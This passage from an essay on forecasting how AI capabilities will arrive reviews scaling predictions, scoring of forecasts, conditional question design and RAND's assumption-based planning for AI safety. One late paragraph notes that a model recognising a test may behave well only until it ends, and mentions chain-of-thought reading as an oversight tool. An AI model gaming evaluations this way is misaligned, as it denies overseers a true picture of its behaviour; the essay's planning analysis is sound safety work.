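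That was a defensible reading, because a falling loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Gwern calculated that a thousand times more compute would reduce GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but said he didn't know what abilities this would bring. In the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, he added that scores on tasks change erratically even when the loss falls smoothly. He was more confident about the method than the capability, which is the reverse of most AI forecasts.

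### Luck, memory and vague wording

Two good forecasts don't show that people can generally predict methods. They are famous because they came true, and Simon and Newell's chess forecast is famous because it failed so badly. There is little to write about when a method turns out as everyone expected, so the well-known cases probably exaggerate both how often methods surprise people and how well a few individuals foresee them.

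The more people write forecasts, the more likely it is that at least one will be right by luck. Suppose each writer has a 5% chance of guessing the order of the stages from chatbots to agents. If five people write scenarios, the chance that at least one gets it right is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. If fifty do, it is 92%. Very few people published anything as detailed as Kokotajlo's scenario in 2021, which counts in his favour, and he challenged critics to produce a better one that they had written that year. But Thane (2025) asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found his scenario a somewhat boring default. If so, part of the credit belongs to that community. Kokotajlo also said he had been lucky with the exact years.

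Vague wording adds to the problem. Kokotajlo predicted "bureaucracies", systems in which several calls to a model pass work to one another. Readers can count this as a forecast of today's teams of agents or, more loosely, of reasoning models. Gwern phrased his passage about an agent trained on thousands of tasks as a question, and in 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes". Reviewers can be generous too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. It counts Diplomacy as an error about the date, since he predicted that AI would beat people at the game in 2025 and it did so in 2022.

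Armstrong and colleagues tried to address these problems in their 2014 study. They broke Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers. The volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned found 102 out of 108 predictions correct, and 127 out of 147.

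By that standard, the evidence about Kokotajlo is thin. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) reports grades that one person gave 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 in about an hour: 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. Technical claims seemed to do better than claims about society, but the grades don't separate claims about method from claims about capability. Kokotajlo was at least willing to call one of his main ideas totally wrong, which is a better sign than Kurzweil's near-perfect marks.

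Armstrong and colleagues also extracted testable predictions from arguments that hardly contained any. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program can't understand Chinese merely by manipulating symbols. They inferred from this that, other things being equal, an AI project that used brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied what the mind does. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this prediction. It is still hard to judge because people disagree about whether a neural network is brain-like, which is why a forecast about method needs categories clear enough for other people to apply.

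Another of their tests is whether the forecast would still have come true if history had gone slightly differently. Gwern's scaling forecast does fairly well. He thought that an older design, the recurrent network, would probably have worked without the Transformer, though at greater cost. His forecast about who would adopt scaling does much worse, because it depended on how the public happened to react to one chatbot.

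A forecaster can also be right on one point and wrong on the next. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted, largely for the right reasons, that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he then concluded that intelligent machines would need something other than digital computers.

### Writing the method into the question

Forecasters can avoid much of this by recording the method before the event. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The forecast ruled out special fine-tuning and allowed only generic software to connect the AI to the game. These conditions are precise, but a single question can't separate method from capability. If only a specially trained AI succeeded, the answer would be no, and the record wouldn't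 show that the capability had arrived.

A set of linked questions works better. Someone could have written these in January 2022, with a deadline of 31 December 2025 for the first four:

| Question | How it would have resolved |
|---|---|
| 1. Will any AI earn a gold-medal score on a new Mathematical Olympiad exam, taking as long as it likes? | Yes |
| 2. Will an AI do so with proofs that a proof assistant accepts? | Yes, on 28 July 2025 (Harmonic) |
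| 3. Will an AI do so with proofs in ordinary language, marked by the Olympiad's coordinators? | Yes, on 21 July 2025 (Google) |
| 4. If the answer to question 1 is yes, which will come first: formal proof, ordinary language or something else? | Ordinary language |
| 5. If ordinary language comes first, will AI write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within a year? | No, by about six weeks |

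Questions 2 and 3 resolve separately, so a forecaster who expected both methods to work gets credit for both. Questions 4 and 5 are conditional, and the organisers cancel them if the condition isn't met. A forecaster who gave 8% on question 1 and 85% to formal proof on question 4 would have committed to a 6.8% chance that gold would come first through formal proof and a 1.2% chance that it would come first through another method. That split would be on record, whereas people now have to guess at it, years later, for the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

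Forecasters have little reason to think hard about a conditional question they expect to be cancelled, and this forecaster sees a 92% chance that the organisers will cancel question 4. The questions should also cover only things that outsiders can observe. Outsiders could not answer a question about whether the winner had trained on formal proofs, since neither OpenAI nor Google has said.

The "something else" in question 4 matters because the list may be incomplete. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Gwern predicted that at least one shift nobody expected would happen within two years. He recalled that diffusion models, now widely used to generate images, had appeared unexpectedly in 2020. He later decided that the shift had been the launch of ChatGPT. The launch also disproved what he called his most important wrong prediction, that the big companies would be too afraid of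 bad publicity to let people use their models directly.

Forecasters should write down their reasons too. On question 4, someone might have written, "I expect formal proof, because reinforcement learning needs an automatic check and nobody has one for English. I would change my mind if a language model did well on a written-proof exam." This lets later readers tell whether a correct answer came from correct reasoning, and it gives forecasters something to watch in the meantime. A full scenario like Kokotajlo's gives reasons at much greater length. He told Collier that writing one can reveal that a plausible story is inconsistent, though every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

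### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Even good questions leave a planner waiting for the answer. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described a way to use that time, which they had developed at RAND for the US Army. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
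2. Pick out the ones that some plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true (or to break it, if the planner would prefer that).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

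Their best example is Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, but prices might collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries dropped an informal limit on how much Soviet gas they bought. Shell's planners listed people whose rise would suggest this was happening, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, the company worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided buying other oil companies at premium prices. When the oil price fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

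This is another example that people remember because it succeeded. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that no one can prove in the short term that a planning method works. They also warn against deleting unlikely assumptions from the list too early, since the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed unlikely enough to delete.

Hedges cost money, so a planner has to decide which to start now. A hedge can wait if the signpost will appear early enough to complete it, or if the organisation can carry it out quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise it should start before there is any sign that the assumption is failing.

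For example, a laboratory that was counting on Lean could have used language models' results on written-proof exams as its signpost. Those results were still very poor a few months before the models won Olympiad gold. A few months was probably enough time to find human graders, but a laboratory that wanted reliable translation into Lean would have had to start work on it before the exam results improved.

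Gwern's own signpost, named in 2020, was whether organisations outside the usual few would begin training very large models. Five months after GPT-3, nobody else had built a model even a tenth of its size. By May 2022, several organisations had built equivalents. That gave anyone whose plans assumed that few organisations would pursue scaling about six months' notice before ChatGPT.

### Choosing between two plans

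In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar wrote that the planning method is not based on a plan's chance of success. Choosing between plans therefore requires a separate calculation.

Suppose plan A succeeds 90% of the time if AI arrives by the expected method and 10% of the time if it arrives by another. Plan B succeeds 60% of the time under any method. If p is the probability of the expected method, A succeeds with probability

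0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

This is greater than 0.6 only when p is more than 0.625, so Plan A is better only if the expected method is more than 62.5% likely. Even a clear favourite may be less likely than that.

Adding a hedge to A changes the comparison. Suppose signposts give timely warning in 70% of the cases where the method is a surprise, and a late switch to another plan then works half the time. Under the wrong method, the hedged version of A succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. Suppose also that preparing the hedge diverts resources from the main plan, which lowers the probability of success under the expected method from 90% to 85%.

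| Chance of the expected method | Plan A | Plan A with a hedge | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 47% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| 62.5% | 60% | 67% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 80% | 60% |

With these numbers, the hedged plan is the best of the three when p is between about 47% and 85%. But the calculation treats all failures alike. If plan A tends to fail unnoticed, a planner should require a higher p before choosing it.

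### The case for specialised plans

The success rate assumed for plan B is optimistic. A plan that suits every method can't exploit the specifics of how a system works, so it may be weak under all of them. If B succeeded only 30% of the time, A would be better whenever the expected method was more than 25% likely.

Real safeguards show the same tradeoff. People can test the behaviour of any AI, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only until it ends. Lean's kernel gives far stronger evidence, but only about formal proofs. Reading the chain of thought helped investigators reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, but it works only on models that do much of their reasoning in text. A planner who had refused to rely on any feature of language models would have given up chain-of-thought reading, one of the most useful tools of the past two years.

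An organisation also has less reason to hedge when others are pursuing the alternatives. In 2020, Gwern described OpenAI as a small laboratory betting everything on scaling. He thought it had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's approach.

Safety researchers can divide the work in a similar way. Suppose five groups each prepare a plan like A for a different method. If AI arrives by any of the five, one group has a plan that works 90% of the time, compared with 60% if everyone had prepared plan B. The 62.5% threshold now applies to the chance that AI arrives by any of the five methods, which is much easier to reach than 62.5% for a single method. But the groups have to share the available money and researchers, and AI developers have to adopt the right plan in time.
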